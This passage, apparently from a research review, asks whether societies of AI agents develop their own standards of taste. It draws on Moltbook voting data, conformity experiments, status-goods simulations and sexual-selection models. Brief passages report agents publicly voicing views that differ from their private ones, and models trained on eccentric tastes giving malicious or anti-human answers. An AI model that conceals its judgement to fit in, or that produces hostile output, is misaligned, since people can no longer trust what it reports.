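(n − 1) / 2n,

which is 33% for an agent with three posts and 49.5% for an agent with a hundred. Agents with little karma tend to have written few posts, so a low share is what one would expect from them even if no agent cared about votes.

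The expected share by chance is at most 50%, so the 60% needs another explanation. The reward may have encouraged the agents. But votes may also have been easier to win in Moltbook's first days, which would make the most popular posts early ones. The flood of token posts could also explain the result, since 356,389 of them appeared on 9 February alone. An agent that had its greatest success in the first week and then minted tokens would appear to have become more active in response to that success.

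The token posts could also explain some of the drift away from personas, because a line of token code resembles hardly any persona. Feng and colleagues measured how similar agents' posts were to the descriptions in their profiles. Average similarity fell from 0.345 before an agent's most popular post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of the 9,214 agents showed a decline. In a separate comparison that included comments, average similarity also fell with time alone, from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 over its first seven days. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers could divide each agent's history at a randomly chosen post instead of the most popular one, much as Net Progress shuffled the votes.

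*Good Question!* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which upvotes led people to ask and answer more questions on a website. The effect on answering lasted at least twelve weeks, while the effect on asking was smaller and had faded by then. A second upvote on a question had no additional effect. No one has yet randomly assigned votes to Moltbook's agents.

Even if Feng and colleagues are right about rewards, their results are compatible with a Net Progress of zero. They measured how much agents posted and how far the agents strayed from their profiles, whereas Net Progress measures whether agents moved in the direction the votes indicated. For example, an agent with a gardener's persona might win 50 votes for a post about tomatoes and then post twice as often, mostly about philosophy. It would be more active and further from its persona, but no closer to the post that people liked.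 A community can also keep to a fixed format while its members ignore votes altogether. Agents learn a standard from feedback only if they move in the direction it indicates, and the evidence from Moltbook suggests that they do not.

### Why the votes taught so little

The votes did little to distinguish good contributions from bad ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of 6.7 million comments had no upvotes, so votes almost never singled out a good reply. Downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes on posts, compared with a typical 10–20% of all votes on Reddit. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. A newcomer would have struggled to learn from these totals what the community considered bad.

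A post's length had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.063). The number of comments had a stronger correlation (0.317), which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to visibility, because early votes move a post up the feed, where more agents see it. On this account, upvotes build on earlier upvotes and resemble draws from the urn more than independent judgments of quality.

The written replies were not much more informative. A classifier trained on human arguments found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered, and a reply that has nothing to do with a poem cannot give the poet a criterion. The classifier found support in 34.2% of comments and conflict in only 0.01%. The conflict figure is probably too low, because hostile comments usually disagree with something, and Feng and colleagues, using a newer language model, found that 3.6% of comments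 on non-hostile posts were openly hostile.

The agents' instructions are part of the explanation. Moltbook's reference file recommended upvoting good posts, but the checklist that agents carried out at each visit did not include this until about 1 March, when it gained an instruction to upvote everything they "genuinely enjoy". The share of comments with upvotes then rose from 4.4% to 4.8% and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly, but these figures rest on only four days of data. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow the checklist and ignore softer advice. The larger effects they report fit this conclusion, but the change in voting is too small to add much support.

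### How far people steered the agents

Some of Moltbook's apparent agent culture was the work of people. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much from the timing of posts. An agent that OpenClaw wakes every four hours should post at fairly regular intervals, and an owner who tells it to post immediately will disrupt that pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. He classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

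Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range and 54.8% in the human-influenced range. The other 29.9% were in between. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted attention outside Moltbook, including a religion based on crustaceans and agents' claims to be conscious. None began with a clearly autonomous agent.

A security breach made it possible to check the method. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it came back. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, well above their normal share. This shows that their owners were paying attention, though not that the owners wrote the posts.

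Irregular timing can have causes other than human direction. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents had irregular timing when they counted both posts and comments. One of these agents had performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which no person could have prompted individually. Li's 54.8% is therefore better understood as the share of accounts that people may have directed. He also found large-scale automation, with four accounts producing 32% of all comments until the platform intervened.

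Estimates of how many people were involved vary. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook advertised. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly all of 106,916 linked accounts on X (formerly Twitter) controlled exactly one agent. The two counts cover different populations, and the second leaves out agents with no linked owner.

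This uncertainty weakens the positive findings more than the negative ones. A person could have written some of the complaints about token spam, or told an agent to write them. But owners who adjusted their agents in response to the votes should have pushed Net Progress above zero, and it stayed at zero.

### Whether models criticise selectively

Moltbook's comments were poor criticism, but that may be because most agents were only working through a checklist. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) asked nine models that can read images to critique 1,227 photographs as well as they could, in 50 to 150 words each. The photographs came from a Reddit community where photographers request criticism, and the researchers also collected the three highest-rated human critiques of each one.

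The human critics were selective, mentioning composition in 48% of critiques, lighting in 23% and mood in 11%. Every model mentioned composition in at least 97% of its critiques and mood in at least 61%. Shortening the models' critiques to 30 to 60 words reduced the coverage, but more than 90% still mentioned composition. The keyword search missed more mentions in the human critiques than in the models', so the true gaps are somewhat smaller.

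A critic that mentions composition in half of its reviews of photographs gives the photographer information just by mentioning it. If it mentions composition in every review, the photographer can learn only from what it says about the composition. A standard could still spread, because the critic could discuss composition every time and condemn it half the time. But a poet agent that receives seven remarks on every poem must guess which of them matters most. The societies of poets described earlier might change their taste by changing how much weight they give each quality, and exhaustive reviews would hide that change.

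Much of what the models wrote also did not depend on the photograph. When the researchers gave them only the photographer's title and description, without the image, the critiques' similarity to the human ones fell by just 0.03 on average, from a little over 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. The scores of the two strongest models in this respect, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, fell by 0.09 and 0.07. This similarity score is a coarse measure, but the result suggests that weaker models rely heavily on a stock critique.

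More capable models write better critiques. Ghiasvand and colleagues had four language models choose the more useful of two critiques of a photograph, one by a person and one by a model. The judges preferred GPT-5.5's critique in 85% to 99% of pairs. Small models tended to describe likely flaws as deliberate choices, while larger ones named the defect and answered the photographer's question. But no people judged usefulness, and every judge favoured the models' critiques less when those critiques were shorter.

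The judges disagreed sharply about weaker work. When comparing critiques by one 8-billion-parameter model with human ones, GPT-4o preferred the model's critique in 81% of pairs, and Claude Opus 5 in only 9%. But Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies, made the same choice in 86% of all pairs. Capable models thus seem able to tell good criticism from bad and, as with research ideas, to agree without having interacted. This makes them more promising candidates for maintaining a standard, but a society of them would also begin with a strong shared idea of what good criticism is.

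### Whether sanctions work

Among people, disapproval often comes with a penalty. Economists study this with a public goods game. Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with small open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Four agents each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put in a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each agent, so a contributor loses 0.6 points for each point it gives, while the group gains 0.6 overall.

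If all four agents contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 points. If one keeps its 20 points while the others contribute everything, it ends with 44 and the others each end with 24. In one version of the game, agents can then spend points to punish one another, and each point spent removes three from the target. If the others spent five points in total on punishing the free rider, it would drop from 44 to 29, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing.

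In human experiments, the option to punish raises contributions. In Bin Tareaf's experiments with agents, it significantly lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, by as much as 53% of the points available. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

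These results do not establish that agents respond perversely to sanctions, because there was little free riding to punish. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, and end at around 15% of their points. Without punishment, eight of the eleven models with complete data ended above 75%, which left plenty of room for contributions to fall. The totals also do not show whom the agents punished. A fine, like a vote, comes without a reason, so its target has to infer the offence. If agents fined generous contributors as well as stingy ones, the targets could not have learned from the fines what the group wanted.

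The models were also small, with no more than 32 billion parameters, and minor changes in presentation could alter their behaviour drastically. In another game, reversing the order of two actions in the prompt cut one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. Bin Tareaf warns against generalising from any one model to agents as a class.

Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game shows more clearly where agents' sanctions come from. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, so a responder who rejects a low offer gives up points to punish the proposer. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a responder received 40 points for rejecting, then presented a fixed series of offers. A responder maximizing its points would now reject every offer below 40.

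Only one of the twelve models, Qwen3-32B, started refusing offers close to the point where people typically do, at about a third of the total. It was also the only one trained specifically to reason. It rejected offers of up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting those two would have earned it more. The model had apparently applied a human idea of an unfair offer instead of working out what this game rewarded. Agents that sanction one another in this way would be enforcing an inherited standard, and could penalise any member that began to develop a different one.

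## What competition for status can produce

Competition for status could push agents away from the standards they inherited. An agent's status is its rank in a group, based on how much the others respect it. A poet that wants more status has a reason to write something the others are not yet writing, and if it succeeds, the others have a reason to imitate it. The hundred poets might therefore stop writing their consoling rhymes even though none of them intended to change the group's taste.

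### Copying the admired

In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that people prefer to copy whoever others respect, a habit now known as prestige bias. A novice often can't tell which of an expert's habits matter, so the deference others show is an easy clue to who is worth copying. Cross and colleagues retell two of Henrich's examples. In one, Amazonian peoples remove the cyanide from bitter manioc in many steps. Someone who skipped a washing step might feel no harm for years, so nobody could learn by trial and error which steps were necessary. In the other, children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy even the pointless movements, while chimpanzees leave them out.

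Prestige bias increases the effect of chance. Suppose 30 of the 100 poets write bare lists. If each poet copies another at random, lists will make up about 30% of the next round of poems. If all the poets instead copy whichever form most of the five most admired poets use, lists will take over about 16% of the time, even when admiration is unrelated to form.

An admirer may also copy the reasons an admired poet gives in its reviews, but what it learns from them depends on why the poet is admired. If the poets admire whoever writes what they already like, they face the same circularity that Hume did with his judges, and prestige will only strengthen the taste they inherited. Prestige earned in some other way could change their taste. For example, if a poet became popular for settling arguments, the others might start to copy its line breaks.

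### Fashion and distinction

People also compete by being different. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that the rich display their position by wasting money and time, for example by buying expensive goods or spending years learning Latin and Greek. A few years later, the sociologist Georg Simmel described the resulting cycle, in which people at the top adopt a fashion to set themselves apart, people below copy it, and those at the top move on.

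The economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer turned the cycle into a formal model in 1995. In it, people drop a fashion once too many low-status people have adopted it, because it no longer signals high status. This can happen without any change in their tastes. Cross and colleagues object that models of this kind explain how a status symbol loses its value but not how a group settled on it. For example, such a model can explain why a man who wants to look professional wears a necktie when everyone else does, but not why he wears a necktie rather than a sash.

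A fashion cycle could keep the poets' work changing forever without giving them a standard of quality, as with the fashion for green coats. In the arts, though, people who want to stand apart usually give reasons, as Bourdieu's rival theatre critics did. A poet competing with a hundred list-writers might object that a list avoids the work of deciding what matters most. The poet would be objecting out of rivalry, but the objection would also apply to future lists and to some essays. The objection would become part of a standard if other poets accepted it and kept using it after lists had gone out of fashion.

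### Fisher's runaway process

Biologists have a precise account of how a group could acquire a strong preference for something with no merit. R. A. Fisher first outlined it in 1915 to explain extravagant ornaments such as very long tails. Suppose some males in a population of birds carry a gene for long tails and some females carry a gene for preferring them. Those females tend to mate with long-tailed males, so their chicks often inherit both genes. The long-tailed sons then attract more mates and spread the preference gene too, which they carry but do not use. The preference becomes more common even though it does not benefit the females who have it.

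Few biologists believed this until the early 1980s, when Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick worked out the mathematics. Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012), in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory*, set out both models. In Kirkpatrick's, t is the share of birds with the long-tail gene and p is the share with the preference gene. From one generation to the next they change by

Δt = ½ × t(1 − t) × A

Δp = ½ × D × A

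where A is the net advantage of a long tail, meaning what it gains a male in matings less what it costs him in survival. D measures how far the two genes occur together. It equals the share of birds with both genes times the share with neither, minus the share with only the tail gene times the share with only the preference gene. If 40% have both, 40% have neither and 10% have each gene alone, D is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15. If the genes were independent, D would be zero and the preference would not spread. But choosy females make D positive simply by choosing.

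Change stops when A reaches zero. Suppose a long tail reduces a male's chance of survival by a fraction s, and a choosy female is a times as likely to mate with a given long-tailed male as with a given short-tailed one. Drossel (2018), in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, describes the combinations of p and t at which the gains and losses cancel. They form a straight line, which in rearranged form is

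p = s(1 + kt) / (k + s), where k = a(1 − s) − 1.

With s at 0.2 and a at 3, for example, k is 1.4. If 15% of females have the preference when the population settles, 14% of males will have long tails. If 20% of females have it, 43% of males will, and if 25% have it, 71% will. Below 12.5%, long tails disappear, and above 30%, every male has one.

Selection brings the population to this line but doesn't favour any point on it. Where the population reaches the line depends on where it started, and chance variation in births and deaths can then move it along the line in either direction, so two populations that began alike may end up with different tastes. Simulations in *Drift Promotes* (2009) suggest that this drift can quickly stop populations from interbreeding, even when they contain a thousand or more breeding animals.

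In Lande's version, tail length and strength of preference vary continuously. Their averages change by ½Gβ and ½Bβ, where β is the selection pressure on tails, G is the heritable variation in tail length, and B measures how much tail length and preference vary together. On a graph of average preference against average tail length, the population therefore moves along a path with slope B/G. The population settles on the line of equilibria if that line is steeper than the path, but if the path is steeper, it moves away from the line at increasing speed. Tails and preferences then both grow until the variation runs out or survival becomes too difficult.

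The models prove that a group can come to share a strong preference for something that harms those who have it, and that chance can determine how strong the preference is. Darwin had already written of "standards of beauty" in animals. In *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds*, the ornithologist Prum (2013) extends the idea to people by defining art as communication that coevolves with its evaluation. For example, Mozart's music changed what audiences thought music could be, and their new expectations affected what later composers wrote. Birdsong also fits the definition because females compare songs before choosing a mate, but alarm calls do not, because birds flee without judging how well the call was given.

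Prum's definition requires much less than a standard of quality does. A female bird that prefers long tails can rank males she has never seen before, but she does not criticise other birds for choosing badly.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

Chicks get both genes from the same parents, but an ordinary agent society has no equivalent form of inheritance. The poets differ only in their notes, so a runaway process among them would need a rule that passed on taste and style together. For example, every week the ten least praised poets could replace their notes with those of the ten most praised. If poets that write lists also tend to praise lists in their reviews, copying a successful list-writer's notes would also spread a liking for lists. If the unsuccessful poets copied only the poems and kept their own reviewing notes, D would stay at about zero and the group's taste would hardly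 change.

A more serious problem is that the line of equilibria is very fragile. In the supplement to their guide, Kuijper and colleagues note that if being choosy costs females anything at all, the line collapses to a single point with no preference and no ornament. The taste that agents inherit from training could have a similar effect. Suppose each round of reviews pulls the share of list-lovers slightly towards b, the share among fresh copies of the model:

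Δp = ½ × D × A + u(b − p).

When some poets write lists and others do not, the population can settle only where A is zero. The first term is then zero, so p must equal b. If every poet writes lists, or none does, D is zero and p must again equal b. As with imperfect copying, such a society can settle only at the taste it started with, however small u is.

The society might never settle, though. Drossel describes a variant by Yoh Iwasa and Andrew Pomiankowski in which preference and ornament cycle endlessly because choosing a mate slightly lowers the chooser's fitness. Both quickly grow extreme, slowly decline, and then quickly grow extreme again. Fashions among agents could follow the same cycle even if inherited taste always pulled them back.

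A preference can also last if its ideal keeps changing. *Beauty beacon* (Ryabko, Vaca and Pazoca, 2023) describes a spirit that pins up a poster of the ideal male and alters it every few seasons. In simulations, following the poster spread through the population even when the spirit killed more than a quarter of the female followers each season. This works because some males always match the changing ideal better than others do. Instead of using a poster, females could take their ideal from the average of a feature that nobody selects for, such as the right half of a peacock's tail. Likewise, an agent society might produce its own changing ideal from accidents in its archive.

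Escalation can also happen without anyone judging. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* describes a similar process in which males signal to intimidate rivals, without any female choice. If poems in an agent society grew steadily longer, the poets might only be trying to outdo one another.

### Fifty agents on first dates

Cross and colleagues looked for status goods in a simulated society of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma-3-27B. Each agent had a persona from Los Angeles, one cheap item of clothing and between a few hundred dollars and more than $100,000 in cash. On each of the simulation's five days, the agents traded food, gadgets, clothing and accessories in five rounds, then went through three everyday events, such as an incident at work. The simulation told agents without food that they were starving.

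In the evening every agent went on a first date with someone new. The software described one item the partner was wearing, chosen at random from the partner's clothes and accessories. The two agents talked for 80 turns and then reflected on the date, and all of this went into their memories before the next day's market. In the comparison condition the agents only traded. A further version, with everyday events but no dates, gave similar results to trading alone. The researchers ran each main condition ten times and measured the share of purchases and bids that went to top-tier status goods, such as Chanel handbags and Rolex watches.

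| Condition | Share of purchases | Share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, trading only | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, with dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, with dates and fixed prices | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, trading only | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, with dates | 29% | 33% |

Social life clearly increased demand. In one run shown in detail, the price of a Chanel handbag rose sharply after the first dates, while in a run without dates it slowly fell. The most expensive status good was not the same in every run, which Cross and colleagues take as a sign that the outcome depends on early accidents. Of their results, this comes closest to showing chance determine the point reached on Fisher's line. But in any market with a few rich bidders, the item that sells for the most will vary somewhat. Many more runs would show whether a good that was the most expensive early on usually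 remained so.

One of the more surprising winners was a Beanie Baby, which Cross and colleagues had included as a cheap alternative to a Labubu, a collectible doll. In one run its price rose from $9 to $200. Gemma's training data probably covered the famous Beanie Baby craze of the 1990s, so the agents may not have developed this taste on their own.

The Labubu itself is a better case because it became popular worldwide after the model's main training cutoff. Its price elasticity was +1.45, meaning that a 1% rise in price went with a 1.45% rise in the quantity agents bought. Economists call something that sells better at a higher price a Veblen good. The elasticity for food was −3.08. The Labubu result was significant at the 5% level, which is modest evidence for one item picked out of a whole catalogue.

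Cross and colleagues repeated the experiment with every price held at its starting level to test whether rising prices increased demand or demand raised prices. If rising prices had attracted the agents, demand should have fallen, but it rose to 48% of purchases, presumably because the agents could afford more. The researchers conclude that hype creates demand, which then drives up prices.

This shows that prices don't need to rise, but a high price may still matter. The Rolex stayed far more expensive than the cheap accessories, so wearing one still showed that an agent had money. A further experiment could test this by pricing the Rolex the same as a street taco.

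The dates may also have raised demand without any copying, by giving agents somebody to dress for. An agent that remembers last night's date and expects another has a reason to buy a good jacket, even if its partner was badly dressed. Fashion did come up in 85.6% of dates, and a specific item of clothing in 48.8%. Running the dates without describing anyone's clothes would separate this effect from copying.

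### What the invented brands rule out

Cross and colleagues ran the experiment with made-up brands to check whether the agents were only repeating what they had read about Chanel and Rolex. Purchases of status goods still rose, from 18% to 29%. The researchers say this confirms that the agents were building new status symbols, not just retrieving old ones from their training data.

The made-up goods, though, had names such as "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" and "Auric Meridian Watch", and the researchers gave them the same quality tiers and price points as the real ones, with similar advertising text. The agents apparently recognised them as luxuries before anyone had shown them that they were. Even without dates, they placed 19% of their bids on invented status goods, compared with 12% on the real ones.

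Cross and colleagues partly address this. In their summary, they claim only to rule out pretraining as the "sole driver", and explain that once a model has learned a general idea of a status symbol, new objects can replace the old ones. On this account, the agents inherited the idea that expensive, beautifully advertised things confer status, and social contact made them want particular examples more. They may therefore have valued the Auric Meridian, a new object, on a basis they already had. There would be stronger evidence that agents develop their own standards if a tin badge with a plain name and a price of $3 became the thing to own in some runs and not in others.

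The agents' purchases also do not show what they would have defended as good, because buying something is different from judging it to be good. The most common theme on their dates was authenticity versus performance. One agent told its date that people's desires were easy to manipulate and blamed late-stage capitalism. The next morning, agents like these were bidding up the price of handbags. Cross and colleagues see a subtler form of status seeking in the conversations, in which the agents show off their taste and moral awareness instead of their money. The conversations may also be what a model trained on the internet predicts two educated people in Los Angeles would say to each other.

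Agents may want whatever they have recently seen. This would be consistent with Cross and colleagues' theory, in which status goods arise through exposure, but it would weaken the case that the agents were competing. The simulation gave agents no rank to lose, and an agent that buys a blazer because its date wore one may not care what anyone thinks of it. If prestige mattered, agents should have copied rich or admired partners more than poor ones. The agents' wealth varied greatly, so the existing records might be enough to test this.

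The same difficulty affects two experiments on behaviour that had little to do with shopping. Agents with a social life shared political outrage videos in 42% of choices, compared with 29% for agents without one. They also chose a large public donation over a small anonymous one or none in 35% of choices, compared with 26%. In both experiments the scenarios included ready-made reactions, such as likes, lost followers or a friend's comment that a donation was "Incredibly generous!", so the approval came partly from the designers.

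### Influencers and local tastes

After five days, Cross and colleagues added new goods and a few agents prompted to act as influencers. The influencers disparaged mainstream luxury as inauthentic and praised either hipster goods or streetwear. In an example run with hipster influencers, a vintage film camera attracted 54 bids on the tenth day, far more than anything else, and sold for between $3,150 and $6,100. With streetwear influencers, hipster goods stayed flat and a limited-edition sneaker sold for as much as $3,400.

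A few persistent agents could thus lead similar societies to develop differently. But the researchers had chosen the goods, the two subcultures and the complaint against luxury, so the agents only spread them.

The complaint also spread less well than the goods did. Agents that had accepted "inauthentic" as a criticism should have lost interest in the Chanel handbag, but it still traded at between $2,000 and $3,900 in both conditions. Cross and colleagues suggest that older, favourable memories of the handbag offset the newer criticism, and that it might decline in a longer simulation. So far, the agents seem to have added the influencers' favourites to their wish lists without adopting the influencers' standard.

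Local tastes were stronger still when agents chose how to order coffee, in the same comparison of Los Angeles and Kerala personas that covered banner colours. The Los Angeles agents favoured oat milk and black coffee, and social contact moved them further towards black. The Kerala agents overwhelmingly chose cow's milk, as in the region's traditional filter coffee. The researchers describe this as social influence amplifying a cultural starting point.

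### Whether agents rank one another

Status competition can create a standard only if agents have a rank order to compete over. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapted a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues. Berger's team paired Air Force enlisted men to judge whether a rectangle contained more black or more white, and told some that their partner was an officer and others that he ranked below them. The theory they were testing predicts that people defer more to a partner they believe outranks them, even when rank is irrelevant to the task.

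In Barkett's version, two models each rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. They then received a description of their partner, saw both ratings and gave a final one. A model counted as deferring if its final rating moved towards its partner's first rating by more than 0.01. Each pair was either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano or one copy and the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models were already far behind the best ones when the thesis appeared. Each of the six conditions had about 500 trials.

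| First and second model | Roles in the prompt | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano and nano | Senior and junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Nano and nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | Senior and junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | Junior and senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5 | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

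When the prompt named a senior expert and a junior trainee and said whose judgement should take precedence, identical models formed a clear hierarchy, with a gap of 35 percentage points. An earlier pilot that mentioned only credentials and expertise had produced a gap of 6 points, which could easily have been chance. Barkett concludes that the models were following instructions more than responding to social signals. If so, the hierarchy came from the prompt rather than from the agents, as would any stylistic preference written into their prompts.

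Barkett also argues that capability matters more than status. The main evidence is that GPT-3.5 deferred to the stronger model about 78% of the time, whether the prompt made it junior or equal, while a copy of nano deferred to its equal only 44% of the time. But when the roles were equal, the stronger model deferred to the weaker one almost as often, in 76% of trials. If the stronger model had recognised that its partner was less capable, it should have deferred less. It also had little evidence of its partner's ability, since the prompts did not name the partner's model and the only sample of its work was a single number.

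A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more often than copies do. Barkett's measure counts deference as a share of all trials, and a model cannot move towards a partner that has given the same rating. Two copies of nano will often agree from the start, which lowers their deference rate even if they readily change their ratings when they disagree. Comparing only the trials where the first ratings differed would show how much of the capability effect remains.

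In the mixed pairs, status had its clearest effect on the higher-ranked model. Calling nano the senior partner cut its deference from 76% to 37%, while calling GPT-3.5 the junior left its behaviour unchanged. High-status agents might therefore help a standard persist by refusing to defer, but they could just as easily preserve a mistake.

When the prompt assigned no roles, the two models deferred equally often, so no hierarchy appeared. This is only weak evidence that agents do not form hierarchies, because each pair met for a single exchange and could not build a reputation. Hierarchies may form in longer simulations. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that authority and a division between centre and periphery emerged over many rounds of production and exchange. However, its agents reason through a chain of emotion, ethics and belief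 that the researchers based on theories of social identity and collective feeling. Those theories may explain much of the hierarchy that emerged.

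## Whether an agent holds the standard itself

An agent that defers to an admired reviewer can sound just like one that agrees with it. Suppose an agent has begun to praise spare prose in its reviews and can explain that ornament makes it hard to tell whether the writer has looked closely at anything. The agent holds this standard itself if it keeps applying it to new work when no other agent is there to approve and nothing in its context reports what the others think. Otherwise it is relying on those cues, and a researcher has to remove them to tell the difference.

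### Context, memory and weights

An agent's standard can be stored in its weights, in its memory (the notes it has saved) or in the rest of its current context, such as its prompt and other agents' messages. The table shows when a standard in each place would survive.

| Where the standard lies | Nobody else present | Notes erased | Prompt rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents' messages | Lost | Kept until the conversation ends | Kept |
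| The prompt | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Saved notes | Kept | Lost | Usually kept |
| The weights | Kept | Kept | Usually kept |

The last column includes "usually" because someone can use a new prompt to tell an agent to ignore its notes or play a character with different tastes.

Suppose a researcher shows the reviewer 100 pairs of passages, one spare and one ornate. When it can read other reviewers' verdicts, it picks the spare passage 90 times. Given 100 similar pairs in a new conversation, with its notes but without the other verdicts, it picks the spare passage 75 times. The researcher then erases the notes, and the number drops to 60. Seeing the other verdicts accounted for 15 of the 90 choices, and the notes accounted for another 15. Any fresh copy of the model with the same prompt would make the remaining 60.

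Unless somebody has retrained the model, an agent without its notes is a fresh copy. Any taste it still shows was there before the society existed, and anything the society added was in the text, so the taste that remains is not necessarily the one the agent really holds.

Whether notes are enough for an agent to hold a standard depends on what they contain. If an agent's notes record only that the group likes spare prose, it has a record of other agents' opinions, and should drop the preference on hearing that the group has changed its mind. An agent whose notes contain the objection to ornament can apply it to a business letter, and can tell the group that its earlier view was right. This second agent seems to hold the standard, even though erasing a file would remove it. A human critic who forgot every book she had read would also lose most of her taste. A taste trained into the weights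 would be harder to erase, but it wouldn't belong to any one agent, because every copy of the model would have it, including copies that had never met the society.

### What an audience does

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) compared what agents say privately and publicly. In each group, 20 agents discussed a norm, such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of them reasons to oppose it and 4 of them reasons to support it. In private, the agents stated their assigned views. In the discussion, between 64% and 94% of the opponents did not voice opposition, depending on the model. A single openly dissenting message set off a large rise in opposition in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o.

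A society like this could appear to have a standard that hardly any of its members hold. However, the opponents' prompts also told them that they wanted to fit in and that the group favoured the norm. When YS removed both statements, 52% to 92% still conformed. The private views also came from the prompt, so the experiment mostly tests which part of its context an agent follows. Because the private question came before the discussion, the results can't distinguish an agent that the others persuaded from one that kept quiet. That would require a second private question afterwards.

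An audience does seem to affect conformity in itself. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public. But removing the audience may not remove most of its influence. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compares how models responded to the same asserted answer with and without a speaker attached, and reports that most of the conformity did not depend on the speaker. A researcher who wants the spare-prose reviewer to judge alone therefore has to remove both the other reviewers and their verdicts from the context.

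### Stances that resist an assigned identity

Agents do sometimes depart from what they are told. In *Beyond Preset Identities* (Zhang, Song and Wang, 2026), 30 GPT-4o agents discussed a planned waste incinerator. Their prompts made ten of them environmental advocates, ten supporters of economic growth and ten neutral. A human researcher joined as a new resident and argued for one side, using either reasons or emotional appeals. The team sorted the agents into three camps before and after. The reasoned environmental argument moved 12 of the 30 into a different camp, and the reasoned economic argument moved 2.

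In an earlier version of the study, Zhang and colleagues called the leanings behind such results "endogenous stances", because they come from the model's training and can override the identity in the prompt. But when the question is whether an agent society developed its own standards, such a leaning counts as inherited, however little the prompt changes it.

The latest version looks more closely at agents that changed position without trusting the person who argued with them. In interviews after the emotional economic appeals, 20 of the 30 agents had moved by at least one point, 19 gave the researcher a trust rating of 3 or lower, and 11 did both. Eight of the 11 were environmental advocates who moved from 7 to 6. They accepted that economic needs mattered but complained that the speaker was one-sided or presented the case badly, and they still put environmental protection first. The other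 three, two growth supporters and a neutral resident, moved away from the position the speaker argued for, so it would have been wrong to count all 11 as persuaded.

The eight advocates behaved much as members of a critical community should. They accepted something from an argument on its merits, even though they distrusted its source, and kept their own basis for judging. Such shifts in response to a distrusted source were about ten percentage points more common in the community than when Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to agents in isolation. The eight agents stayed on the side their prompt had assigned, but the model apparently leans towards that side anyway, so it is unclear whether the prompt or the model's leaning kept them there. How firmly agents hold a position also varies by model. Across the four kinds of appeal, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash moved by about a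 fifth of a point or less on average, while those on the small Llama 3.1 moved by about two points.

### Getting a taste into the weights

A society's taste can outlast its texts only if someone trains a model on what the society produced. What the model learns depends on what else is in the training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When the team added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and then tested the model without it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The team thinks the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put little pressure on the model to adopt it as a general habit.

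The same thing could happen to the poets. If a developer trained a model on December's reviews with the reviewers' notes still in the context, the notes would account for the dislike of ornament, and the model might not show that taste without them. Removing the notes before training should make the model learn the taste itself. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, so other kinds of training may work differently.

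They also trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models learned these tastes, but they also gave some malicious or anti-human answers to unrelated questions, which did not happen after training on popular tastes. Training can evidently put an eccentric taste into a model's weights, but it may also change the model's behavior in other ways.

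### Training on one's own verdicts

Developers already have a method for putting a model's judgements into its weights. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both writer and judge:

1. **Generate.** The model writes four answers to a new request.
2. **Judge.** The same model scores each answer out of five against written criteria, including relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the software averages the scores.
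3. **Form a pair.** The best-scoring answer becomes the winner and the worst-scoring one the loser. The software discards ties.
4. **Train.** An algorithm called direct preference optimisation makes the winner more probable relative to the loser.
5. **Repeat.** The new model writes and judges the next batch.

A reward model built from human ratings usually stays fixed while the main model trains. Here the judge changes whenever the writer does, so in principle its standard could change too.

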